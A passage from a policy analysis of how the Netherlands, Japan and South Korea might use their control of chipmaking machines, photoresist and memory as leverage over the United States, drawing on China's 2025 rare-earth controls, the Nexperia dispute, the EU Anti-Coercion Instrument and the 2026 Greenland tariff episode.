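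#### An EUV machine in China?

ASML also had to answer Lutnick's claim, made around the start of the summer, that an EUV machine might have reached China. Casteels reports that the company said it had never shipped China an EUV system or a part made specially for one.

The denial is plausible, since an EUV machine is enormous, needs constant attention and sends data back to ASML. But the company had an interest in denying the claim, and outsiders cannot settle the question without public evidence. The allegation still put pressure on ASML while Congress was considering the MATCH Act, because it suggested that Dutch controls were leaking. Šefčovič responded to the general charge in November, saying that European export controls had no leaks.

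#### What the bill would do to Dutch leverage

The MATCH Act would set a date after which the United States had to act, and Trump could not easily trade that deadline away in Miami. This seems to increase American power over the Netherlands, but it would also limit the president's room to bargain. A president who can relax controls can offer to do so in return for concessions, and the newsletter Amuse on X objects that Congress would be taking away that choice.

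The bill would also weaken any later US threat to ASML's Chinese sales, because it would already have cut much of that revenue. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has said that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. That is about €6.5 billion on expected sales of €44–45 billion. ASML is usually said to earn only $1 billion to $1.5 billion from servicing in China, so the estimate probably includes machines that it would no longer sell. If ASML lost €6.5 billion, only about €2.5 billion of its Chinese sales would remain for the United States to threaten.

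The change to a licence for servicing would preserve some of this leverage, because Commerce could grant permission and later withdraw it. Reiners expects the White House to have considerable discretion over enforcement either way. But if the largest Dutch company had already lost most of its Chinese market, the Dutch government would have less to fear from another American rule, and its voters might well be angrier.

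### What else the United States could withhold

Besides using the FDPR, the United States could stop supplying parts, design software, chips, cloud computing or AI models. It could also use tariffs, financial sanctions or its military commitments. These measures would take effect at very different speeds, and some would hurt American companies almost as much as the supplier. The table gives rough judgements, assuming the president is willing to act at once.

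| Means | How soon it would start to hurt | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Parts for chipmaking machines | Weeks to months | Fewer machines and chips for its own companies |
| Chip-design software | Weeks to months | Lost sales and more interest in rival software |
| AI chips | Months | Lost sales, though other customers would take the chips |
| Cloud services | Hours to days | Lost business and lasting distrust |
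| AI models | Hours | Lost business and lasting distrust |
| Tariffs | Days to months | Higher prices for American buyers |
| Financial sanctions | Days | Less confidence in the dollar system |
| Military protection | Immediately as a fear, years in practice | A weaker position against Russia or China |

Withholding parts makes sense mainly after a complete cut-off. If the Dutch stopped all EUV exports, the United States would lose nothing more by withholding the light sources, since it would not get the machines anyway. But if the Dutch stopped only shipments to the United States, withholding the light sources would also halt the machines that TSMC was still receiving.

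The software and computing measures have recent precedents. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told the main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence, and it lifted the restriction in early July. Eastland reports that in November 2026 the department issued a rule to keep Chinese companies from using large clusters of AI chips in foreign data centres. The June order on Anthropic's models showed that the government could exclude foreigners from American AI within days, even by accident. Both measures against China targeted a rival, however, and the United States would find it more awkward to treat the Netherlands the same way.

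### Retaliation against the Netherlands

The Netherlands would be most exposed to measures against ASML. Besides blocking its Chinese sales, the US government could take control of its American sites, deny visas to its staff or order American companies not to work with it. All of these would reduce the supply of machines to American chipmakers, so the president would have to decide how much damage to the United States to accept.

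The United States could retaliate outside the chip industry by cutting off digital services. Dutch ministries, hospitals and companies depend heavily on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Losing their cloud services would disrupt the Netherlands much more, and much sooner, than a Dutch ban on new chipmaking machines could disrupt the United States. But a cutoff would also persuade other Europeans to move their data elsewhere, and the American companies would lobby hard against it.

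The Dutch have seen American financial pressure on a small scale. In 2025 the United States sanctioned the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which sits in The Hague. Some of them said they had lost bank cards and accounts with American companies. In November 2026 The Hague Insider reported that the Dutch government was seeking talks with Washington as the court faced possible sanctions. The United States has the legal tools to sanction Dutch ministers or a Dutch bank, though that would be a far larger step against an ally.

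The Netherlands is better protected from American pressure than Japan or South Korea because it belongs to the EU and NATO. The United States can put tariffs on Dutch products alone, as it did to selected European countries during the dispute over Airbus subsidies, but the EU would decide how to respond and could use access to its whole market as leverage. The United States could hardly withdraw NATO protection from one small country between Germany and Britain without alarming all the other members. It could more easily single out the Netherlands by delaying weapons deliveries or withholding intelligence. The Dutch air force flies American F-35 fighters, which depend on American software and spare parts.

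EU membership protects the Netherlands only if the other members approve of what the Dutch have done. European governments have backed the Netherlands against the MATCH Act because it is an American rule that would harm ASML. They might be less supportive if the Dutch had started the dispute by withholding machines, particularly if the United States retaliated against German cars.

### Retaliation against Japan

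Japan would lose little by refusing to sell photoresist, but the United States could respond with tariffs on Japan's other exports. Japan exported about $40 billion worth of cars to the United States in 2024, about eighteen times the yearly world sales of Japanese resist. If car exports stayed at that level, an extra tariff of ten percentage points would come to about $4 billion a year, more than the value of all those resist sales.

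The United States has already used tariffs to put pressure on Japan. In April 2025 it raised its tariff on Japanese cars from 2.5% to 27.5%. In September it lowered the rate to 15% in return for Japan's promise to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States. During the talks the Japanese finance minister, Katsunobu Kato, said on television that Japan's large holdings of US government debt could be used as a bargaining tool. Two days later he said that Japan was not considering selling them as a negotiating tactic. Japan also made no public use of its position as a supplier of chip materials. Kato's retreat suggests that a Japanese government might be reluctant to threaten to withhold photoresist.

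American rules on sales to China can also hurt Japanese toolmakers. The MATCH Act covers Tokyo Electron, which gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times. In a dispute over photoresist, the United States could press Tokyo Electron, giving its executives a reason to lobby the Japanese government to give in.

Military protection would be the strongest American leverage. About 55,000 American troops are based in Japan, which faces China, North Korea and Russia and has no nuclear weapons. A president might frighten Tokyo just by raising doubt about whether he would defend Japan. Withdrawing the troops would also hurt the United States, which needs its Japanese bases to operate near Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its AI chips. Japanese officials know this, but Japan has more to lose than the United States if they misjudge whether he would withdraw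 them.

### Retaliation against South Korea

South Korea is similarly exposed, and it also borders a hostile North Korea. About 28,500 American troops help defend the South. As with Japan, the United States could reduce this commitment without asking any other ally, but this would weaken its own position in Asia.

Korean chipmakers also depend on American permission and machines. When the United States extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to Huawei's chip purchases in 2020, Samsung and SK hynix stopped selling memory to Huawei, one of their large customers. Since December 2024, the same kind of rule has restricted their sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. Both companies make a large share of their ordinary memory at factories in China, and they need American licences to bring equipment into those factories. The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned factories from its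 countrywide ban. This exemption is valuable to South Korea, but Congress or the Commerce Department could narrow it.

American companies could also stop supplying the Korean chipmakers' factories in South Korea. The MATCH Act's list includes the tools that etch and fill the vertical holes in stacked memory, and American companies are leading makers of them. Without parts and servicing for those tools, the Korean chipmakers would eventually struggle to produce HBM for anyone. But American AI companies would then have to wait even longer for memory after the dispute ended. A ban on the design software that the Koreans use for their chips would have the same drawback. Both measures are useful as threats, but carrying them out would be poor policy unless the United States had given up on getting Korean memory soon.

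The United States would do better to put tariffs on goods that Americans can buy elsewhere. South Korea sells many cars in the United States and, like Japan, accepted a 15% tariff on them in 2025 and promised large investments. The American tariff proposal of November 2026 followed the same logic by sparing memory chips. A Korean government that stopped HBM exports could expect more such tariffs, which would hurt carmakers and other exporters who had no part in the decision.

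## China's rare-earth controls and the Nexperia dispute of 2025

The best evidence that a supplier can change American policy comes from China. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and the United States twice made concessions to restore supply. That autumn China also put pressure on the Netherlands by banning exports of chips that cost a few cents each, and the Dutch government partly backed down within two months.

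### Licences for seven metals

The strongest magnets contain the rare earth neodymium, but they weaken when they get hot. Makers therefore add a little dysprosium or terbium, two scarcer rare earths, to magnets for car motors and weapons. According to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), China mined 60% and refined 91% of the world's rare earths for magnets in 2024, and made an even larger share of the finished magnets.

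China had tried a smaller restriction in December 2024. When the Biden administration tightened its controls on chip technology, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and weapons. On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences for exports to any country of seven rare earths and magnets made from them. Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* lists dysprosium and terbium among the seven.

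Like Japan in 2019, China required export licences instead of imposing a ban. Korean chipmakers had kept working under Japan's rule, but China's rule led factories to stop production. Exporters waited weeks for a decision, and China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week that month, Suzuki suspended production of a small car, and European parts makers had shut several production lines by early June. The first large stoppages came within about seven weeks of the rule.

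### The June deal

The United States and China had agreed in Geneva on 12 May to cut their tariffs, and American officials expected rare-earth shipments to resume. When few did, the United States restricted its own exports of chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engines to China. In London in June, China agreed to review and approve export applications and the United States agreed to cancel its restrictions, according to S&P Global's *China, US establish trade framework for 'controlled item' exports* (2025). Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry says dialogue, cooperation are right way* (2025) confirmed on 4 July that the United States had begun cancelling them.

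This was a small concession, because the United States gave up restrictions that it had imposed only weeks earlier, perhaps to have something to trade. It made a larger one in July, when it said it would again let Nvidia sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip that it had blocked in April. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement over magnets. But Nvidia's chief executive had also lobbied hard for those sales, arguing that Chinese developers should keep using American chips. He may already have been persuading the government, with rare earths only adding to the case.

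Farrell and Newman, whose theory of weaponized interdependence dates from 2019, call the June deal "the true opening of the age of weaponized interdependence" in their 2025 essay *The Weaponized World Economy*. The United States had used chokepoints against others for two decades, and now China was using one against it. The case fits their 2019 view that China was gaining this kind of power, but it does little to support the idea that a small state could have it.

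### The October controls and the Busan deal

On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions on listed companies to any company they owned by half or more. DLA Piper's *US trade deal with China update* (2025) calls this the Affiliate Rule. It brought many Chinese subsidiaries under American controls at once.

China answered on 9 October with new export controls. According to Liu (2025), in *China's Long Economic War*, they covered five more rare earths and a wide range of processing technologies. China also copied the logic of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. A company in any country would have needed Chinese permission to export a product if Chinese rare-earth materials made up more than 0.1% of it, or if its maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. China would have reviewed exports of rare earths for making advanced chips separately, case by case. ASML's machines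 contain rare-earth magnets, so China could in principle have slowed the supply of chipmaking equipment to everyone.

Trump threatened a 100% duty on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software, as Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* recounts. He did neither. He met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and the two agreed to a one-year truce. The American account is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025):

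- The United States suspended the Affiliate Rule for a year from 10 November and took ten percentage points off its tariffs on Chinese goods.
- China suspended the October controls and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite.
- China also promised to buy American soybeans, curb exports of the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and drop its investigations of American chip companies.

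The United States suspended the Affiliate Rule after it had been in force for six weeks. *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*, a note by the law firm Wiley, says the suspension was in return for China delaying its October controls. The public record contains no more direct exchange of an American export control for foreign supplies. Geopolitechs' *General License for Rare Earths and Critical Minerals* points out that Beijing could now say it had disproved Washington's claim that export controls were not negotiable.

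The two governments described the rest of the deal differently. The White House said that general licences amounted to removing China's controls. China did not mention general licences in its statement, and the April licensing rule stayed in force. Under Chinese law, a general licence lets an approved exporter ship repeatedly to named customers for up to three years. Geopolitechs therefore interprets the promise to mean that China would keep its licensing system but give some companies licences lasting longer than the previous six months.

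### Other reasons for the American concessions

Rare earths were only part of the pressure on Trump. China had stopped buying American soybeans in May, which hurt farmers in states that had voted for him. It was also offering things he wanted, including fentanyl controls. The Straits Times' *US raises concerns on China trade deal compliance* reports that his administration wanted to avoid a confrontation that would strain the economy before the midterm elections of November 2026. A president with different priorities might have held out longer.

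The timing still suggests that rare earths were the main cause. Both American retreats followed Chinese restrictions on them, in June after factories had closed and in October after China threatened much harsher restrictions. The dispute over soybeans cannot explain why the United States gave way on an export control in particular. It's reasonable to conclude that the shortage made Washington negotiate and that the other issues helped decide the terms.

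China's gains were also limited. It got the United States to withdraw new measures aimed at China, but it did not get the best chips. Trump said after Busan that Nvidia's Blackwell processors would stay off the Chinese market. On 16 November 2026, three days before he met Xi again in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips abroad. The rule requires licences to ship these chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. Eight days later it extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, as Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports, but kept the ban on sales to military users.

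An economist quoted in the Straits Times article *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* advised Beijing to hold off on new rare-earth controls because reimposing them would destroy the truce. A supplier that has given up a threat in exchange for a truce therefore has a reason not to use the threat again.

China has kept some pressure on the United States by delivering rare earths slowly. Its rare-earth exports to the country in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data cited by the Ukrainian news site 24tv. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, blamed parts of the Chinese government that he called "quite bureaucratic". According to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026), he said in November that shipments must rise before Washington would consider extending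 the truce past 10 January 2027. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay is deliberate.

### What made the Chinese threat believable

China's leverage came first from its near-monopoly in rare-earth refining. Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near-monopoly to control a chokepoint. Carmakers also felt the effect quickly, because they use rare-earth magnets in every car and held small stocks.

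The controls put little Chinese revenue at risk, so the supplier's own losses, *C* in the two-part test set out earlier, were very small. The US Geological Survey valued all American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, excluding magnets, at about $170 million, while Americans bought more than $400 billion of goods from China that year. The damage from retaliation, *R*, was potentially enormous, but much of it had already occurred. American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% within a week of the April controls, and at that level a further increase could stop little additional trade.

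China also had the rules and staff to run export licensing. Its rules on general licences date from 2009, and its officials were used to asking exporters who the final customer was. They could approve magnets for washing machines while refusing them for missiles. China does not depend on American troops for its defence, so the United States could not respond by casting doubt on an alliance.

| | Chinese rare earths | Dutch EUV machines | Japanese EUV resist | Korean HBM |
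|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world supply | 91% of refining | 100% | 90–95% | About 80% |
| Time to effect | About seven weeks | One to four years; perhaps a few months if servicing stops | About three months | Five to ten weeks |
| Yearly revenue at risk | About $170 million, without magnets | €4.1 billion (American soil) to €32.7 billion (all ASML sales) | About $2.2 billion (all resist) | About $65 billion |
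| Licensing | In use for all destinations | Needed for Taiwan and South Korea, not for the United States; doubtful for servicing | Needed for all destinations | In place for strategic goods |
| American military protection | None | NATO | About 55,000 troops | About 28,500 troops |

The times for the three suppliers are the earlier estimates for a complete halt. China's time was observed under a partial halt, and a complete one would have worked faster.

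Japan's photoresist comes closest to Chinese rare earths on the first four rows of the table. South Korea could act about as fast as China did, but would do far more damage to its own economy. The Dutch monopoly is the most complete, but a ban on new machines would take the longest to hurt.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all differ from China in the last row of the table, and the other rows are unlikely to make up for that difference. The table also leaves out that China is a huge buyer of American goods. Besides restricting rare earths, China could threaten to buy fewer American soybeans and aircraft and to investigate American companies, while each of the three suppliers has one main threat. China could also target its restrictions more precisely, because many of its magnets go straight to the factories it wants to affect, while Dutch machines and Japanese resist reach American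 AI companies mainly through Taiwan.

China has already lost some leverage by using the threat. BMW and Renault sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths, and The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* predicts that other companies will follow, making the controls less effective each time China uses them. In July 2025 the US defence department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, the main American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The Economist may be right about the next decade, but that is little help to carmakers this year. American officials were still asking China for faster shipments in November 2026, some 19 months after the first controls.

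### The Dutch order and the Chinese export ban

Nexperia, a former Philips business based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips that switch and regulate current in cars and household electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Nexperia makes many of its wafers in Europe but relied on a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, to cut them into chips and package them. About 70% of its shipments came from that plant before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

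The United States put Wingtech, Nexperia's Chinese owner, on its list of restricted companies in December 2024. Jacobs reports in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff* that American officials then warned the Dutch more measures were likely unless Nexperia removed its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng. The Affiliate Rule of 29 September 2025 would have put Nexperia under the same restrictions as Wingtech.

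On 30 September the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act, which protects essential supplies, to take the final say over Nexperia's decisions, citing security of supply. An Amsterdam court separately suspended Zhang in October and put almost all of Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under independent administration.

China stopped exports of finished chips from the Dongguan plant on 4 October, according to Jacobs in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*. Within weeks, this led Honda to halt production of some cars, Nissan to cut output at two factories, and Mercedes-Benz to search for other suppliers. The chips were old designs that other companies also make, but carmakers have to test a replacement part before relying on it, and they can't finish a car with one part missing.

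The deal Trump and Xi reached in Busan included a Chinese promise to let the plant resume trade, and China eased the ban in early November. On 19 November, seven weeks after issuing his order, Karremans suspended it and called this a "show of goodwill". But the court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

### A company split in two

Nexperia's internal dispute continued after the governments made peace. The Chinese unit accused the Dutch headquarters of cutting off its wafers, and the headquarters accused the unit of ignoring instructions. In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation of the company and upheld Zhang's suspension, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. The court found signs that he had changed the company's strategy without consultation because of the threat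 of sanctions.

Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, asking for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. By August the court had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related equipment maker. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell 93% in the first nine months of the year.

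On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims and stop obstructing Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million. It also let the officials it had appointed look for new investors. Those officials say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect separated from the rest of the group (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese unit has found other sources of wafers. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

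### Retaliation through a cheap part

The Dutch government had legal power over Nexperia's headquarters, but China had legal power over the plant that finished most of the chips, which mattered more in a dispute over deliveries. ASML's reliance on an American light source is a similar weakness, but the Dutch are aware of it.

Nexperia's chips would have ranked far down a list of Dutch imports from China by value, yet a shortage of them stopped car factories on several continents. The losses fell largely on German and Japanese carmakers, which had no say in the Dutch decision and strong reasons to want it reversed. A government can prepare its own voters for retaliation, but it has much less control over how long other countries will tolerate it.

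The Dutch had little part in the settlement either. They had acted under American pressure, which came partly from a US rule. A few weeks later, the United States suspended that rule and negotiated the chips' release as part of its own deal with China. If the Netherlands withheld machines from the United States, it could not count on a larger power to bargain for it.

The episode also suggests that *R* could be larger than an estimate based on obvious targets, such as car exports. American officials could instead look for an obscure component or software licence that Dutch or German factories would need a few months to replace. Cutting it off might cost American companies almost nothing, and the Dutch might not learn how much they needed it until they lost it.

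## Whether the three suppliers could act together

The Dutch government acted alone when it took control of Nexperia's decisions, and it had little say in how the dispute ended. Three suppliers acting together against the United States would be harder to isolate, and American buyers would have fewer alternative sources. But such cooperation has little precedent. The Netherlands and Japan coordinated their restrictions on chip equipment in January 2023, but at Washington's request and against China.

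### What a joint threat adds

Some of the best substitutes for each supplier's goods come from one of the other two. Nikon's immersion machines, from Japan, can substitute for some Dutch lithography machines, and memory from Micron's factory in Hiroshima can substitute for South Korean memory. South Korea's Dongjin Semichem makes resist that can substitute for some Japanese resist.

A joint cut-off would close these routes, although Belgium would have to stop JSR's joint venture there from selling photoresist. If half of Micron's HBM depended on its Hiroshima plant, accelerator output would fall to 20% of the planned level once stocks ran out if South Korea acted alone, and to 10% if Japan took part too.

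The damage from the three cut-offs would overlap, because factories use the goods together. A factory without photoresist cannot use its EUV machines, so losing ASML's engineers as well would make little difference for the first few months. A joint cut-off would mainly be harder to outlast than a single one. The United States might get around one of the losses within a year or two, but it would have to get around all three before accelerator production recovered.

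Having partners also changes what a supplier stands to gain or lose by carrying out its threat. In the earlier invented example, a single supplier seeking a prize worth 60 would lose by carrying it out. Now suppose three such suppliers act together, their chance of success rises to 0.7, and the United States divides the same total retaliation among them. The last column of the table shows what happens if one of them leaves and the chance of success falls to 0.6.

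| For each supplier | Acting alone | Three together | Two, after one leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Expected gain | 30 | 42 | 36 |
| Lost sales | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Retaliation | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| Result | −25 | +7 | −4 |

The three would go ahead, but each would expect to gain only 7. An American exemption worth more than 7 to one member, such as a lower tariff on its cars, would persuade it to leave. The other two would then expect to lose by continuing, so they would stop as well. By granting one small exemption, the United States would avoid having to choose between losing 40 by making a concession and losing 100 from a cut-off.

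A member might leave even without an American offer if it thought the others would continue, because it would then have a 0.6 chance of enjoying the prize without giving anything up. In this example, the others would stop if it left. A larger coalition could manage without any one member, so the temptation to leave would be stronger. Members could reduce it by demanding something that only they would receive, such as guaranteed access to AI models, since safer AI would also benefit countries that had risked nothing.

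All of this assumes that the United States has a fixed amount of retaliation to divide among the members. It could instead hit each member as hard as it would have hit one, and then each would lose 55 for an expected gain of 42. No member can bear more than 17. Retaliation may be limited because it also hurts Americans. They can buy Japanese cars if a tariff makes Korean ones expensive, but they would have few imports left to choose from if the tariff also covered Japan and Europe. However, President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world at once in April 2025, so he may not be much more reluctant to target three members than one.

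### How the coalition could come apart

The tariff talks of 2025 were a partial test of whether the suppliers could act together. The EU, Japan and South Korea all wanted the United States to lower its tariffs on their cars, and together they had considerable bargaining power, but each negotiated alone. Japan reached a deal on 22 July, the EU on 27 July and South Korea on 30 July, and all three accepted a rate of 15%. Once Japan had a lower rate, Korean and German carmakers faced a disadvantage in the American market until South Korea and the EU reached their own deals.

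Chip companies in the three countries compete with one another. A Dutch ban would bring orders to Nikon, and a Korean one would let Micron's factory in Hiroshima sell everything it could make at almost any price. A Japanese ban would give Korean photoresist makers the customers they have been trying to win since 2019. To keep the coalition together, each government would have to stop its own companies from taking this business.

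Japan and South Korea would also have to trust each other over goods they quarrelled about in 2019. Samsung and SK hynix need Japanese EUV resist, so the Korean government would want a firm promise that a joint licensing system would never be used against the two companies. Relations have been much better since 2023, but a new government in either country could revive the dispute.

The three governments fear different countries. The Dutch rely on the United States mainly against Russia, South Korea relies on it against North Korea, and Japan worries most about China. Washington could therefore offer each of them something that mattered little to the others, and would not have to win over all three. A promise about weapons for Ukraine might be enough to persuade the Dutch, and a promise about US troop numbers in South Korea might be enough to persuade Seoul.

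Taiwan would almost certainly stay out, because it depends on American protection and a cut-off would hurt TSMC first. For the same reasons, Taiwanese officials would have strong reason to warn Washington about the coalition's plans. If Taiwan did join, the coalition could halt production of American accelerators directly and would hardly need to withhold machines or photoresist.

The members would also worry that a cut-off would help China, though this worry seems exaggerated if the cut-off is short. Even if a complete Korean halt cut Nvidia's output to 28% of its plan for a year, Nvidia would still make at least seven times as much AI compute as Huawei, judging by Epoch AI's forecast. A cut-off lasting several years would be more dangerous, particularly since Chinese companies are much closer to American ones in models than in chips. The coalition could keep its restrictions on China throughout,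 but it would then give up the obvious alternative customer.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU already has a procedure for answering economic threats jointly, which it adopted in 2023. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), coercion exists when a foreign state applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state do something, or stop doing it. The EU can respond in these steps:

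| Step | Who decides | Normal time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | 4 months |
| Declare that it is coercion | Council of member governments, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Demand that it stop, hold talks and judge whether they have failed | European Commission | 6 months |
| Adopt countermeasures and bring them into force | European Commission, with a committee of member states | 3 months after adoption |

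The process would take about 15 months if every step ran to its time limit, but the EU is free to move faster. If the foreign state has only made a threat, the countermeasures take effect on the day it carries out the threat.

A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single country has a veto (Invezz, *What is EU's anti-coercion instrument, and can it stop Trump on Greenland?*, 2026). But four countries can block a decision if they have more than 35% of the population between them. Germany, Italy and two medium-sized members would be enough, and American tariffs on German cars could help bring such a group together.

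The countermeasures can include export licences, according to IEU Monitoring (2023), so the EU could in principle restrict ASML's sales to the United States. This would give the Dutch a firmer legal basis than they have now, because a general authorisation covers most of those shipments. The United States would also find it harder to punish the Netherlands alone, because the restriction would come from 27 countries. If the American measure broke international law, the regulation would allow the EU to set aside obligations it owed the United States, which might answer the objection that export bans violate WTO rules. However, the Dutch would lose some control over ASML, since the other members could outvote them.

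The EU could use the instrument to respond to coercion, but not to demand that American companies slow down AI development. The June suspension of Anthropic's models probably wouldn't count as coercion, because Washington was not asking European governments for anything. Countermeasures must not exceed the injury to the EU, so a modest tariff could hardly justify withdrawing ASML's engineers from every American factory.

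The MATCH Act comes closer to the definition, since it would impose American controls on allies' goods unless the allies changed their own export rules. The EU would also have to consider whether the United States had a legitimate and internationally recognised concern, and whether it had first tried in good faith to settle the matter. American officials could point to the months of talks the bill provides for, and to the Dutch government's own restrictions on China.

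Japan and South Korea could take part in a European response, though they would have to act under their own laws. The regulation requires the Commission to consult or cooperate with other countries that face the same or similar coercion, which can include coordinating responses. This is the closest thing there is to a legal framework for a joint cut-off.

### The Greenland dispute of January 2026

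On 17 January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with new tariffs because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a self-governing territory of Denmark. All eight had sent troops to the island, according to *Trump escalates dispute over Greenland by targeting European allies with tariffs* (Kohut, Maślanka and Menkiszak, 2026). The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June and stay until the United States had bought Greenland. Six of the eight were EU members, including Denmark, Germany, France and the Netherlands.

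*The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026), by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, said it was difficult to imagine a clearer case of economic coercion. It urged the EU to trigger its anti-coercion instrument, arguing that if governments failed to do so now, nobody would believe they could ever respond together. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, was the most prominent supporter, saying in Davos that "we should not hesitate to deploy it" (Daily Sabah, *Macron*, 2026). The French and German finance ministers said they would not give in to blackmail (Euronews, 2026).

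The EU also had a quicker option. In 2025 it had prepared tariffs on American goods worth about €93 billion, then suspended them after its trade deal with Trump. The suspension was due to expire on 7 February, so the Commission could bring the tariffs into force by letting the suspension lapse. The European Parliament also held up a law to carry out the EU's side of the deal.

Fortune's *Macron urges EU to wield trade bazooka against Trump's tariffs* (2026) reported on the morning of 21 January that the EU was preparing countermeasures. Later that day, four days after threatening the tariffs, Trump dropped them, saying that he had agreed the outline of a deal on Greenland with Mark Rutte, the former Dutch prime minister who now heads NATO. The EU did not yet know whether it had the votes to use its anti-coercion instrument. SWP (2026), a German foreign-policy institute, had just estimated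 that countermeasures under the instrument would take four to six months, even if the EU started within two weeks.

It is hard to say how much Europe's resistance contributed to Trump's retreat, because American share prices had fallen sharply the day before and some Republicans in Congress disliked the idea. Drezner warns about such cases, in which a threat may have worked without anyone carrying it out. The episode does show that large European governments will publicly back a small one when its territory is at stake. They might do less for a Dutch government that wanted better access to AI models.

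Bruegel named export restrictions as one possible countermeasure, along with more tariffs and barring American companies from public contracts, but did not mention chip machines. It isn't clear whether ministers discussed them privately. Restricting ASML's exports to the United States would have been an odd first choice, because a ban on new machines would have taken years to hurt the United States and the tariffs were two weeks away.

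### Proposals for pooling leverage

Bruegel has also argued more generally for indispensability, the idea that Europe is safer when other powers need its products than when it tries to make everything itself. The Centre for Future Generations, another think tank in Brussels, proposes that governments prepare their responses to coercion in advance and set up a solidarity fund. Prepared responses would help governments act sooner. The 2025 tariff package was useful in January 2026 because officials had already chosen the goods, and they could also draft export rules for spare parts or photoresist in advance.

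A solidarity fund would deal with the weakness in the coalition example. If the United States directed all 30 of its retaliation at one member, that member would lose 55 for an expected gain of 42, while the other two would each gain a net 17. If those two each paid 10 into a fund for the targeted member, all three would again gain a net 7 each.

The fund would also make it harder for the United States to draw a member away. The other two could give a wavering partner as much as their combined gain of 14, so an American exemption would have to be worth more than 21 to that partner instead of 7. But if the United States loses about as much from an exemption as the member gains, it would still lose less by exempting one member than by making a concession, from which it would lose 40.

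Compensating the Japanese resist makers would be manageable, but the Dutch and Japanese governments are unlikely to promise SK hynix and Samsung the roughly $65 billion a year that HBM brings in. The compensation fund would be more realistic if it covered only losses from retaliation against other industries, such as farming and carmaking, and left the chip companies to rely on their recent profits.

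Pooled export licensing would go further. The three governments would agree on a list of goods and on conditions for buyers, share information about customers, and issue licences only on those terms. If one refused a buyer, the others would too. The companies would then be less likely to pick up one another's orders, and a government under pressure could tell Washington that it was not free to make an exception. Western countries did something like this during the Cold War through a committee called CoCom, which restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Each member still issued its own licences, though, and the United States was the leading member.

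Washington would notice a joint licensing office long before the office refused a licence, and might then begin paying for substitutes, as South Korea did in 2019. It would be safer to start with an office that had an ordinary purpose, such as keeping the same goods out of China or Russia. Its members could later use it to withhold supplies from the United States, but they might never agree to do so, because by then its staff and routines would be built around cooperating with the United States.

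### Pax Silica

All three suppliers have joined an American-led group, Pax Silica, rather than forming one of their own. The United States launched it in December 2025 to coordinate chip and AI supply chains among friendly countries and make them less dependent on China. Its founding declaration describes a reliable supply chain as "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

Norway became the fifteenth signatory of Pax Silica in May 2026, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Norway Joins Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten more countries signed in late June, bringing the total to at least 25. The members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

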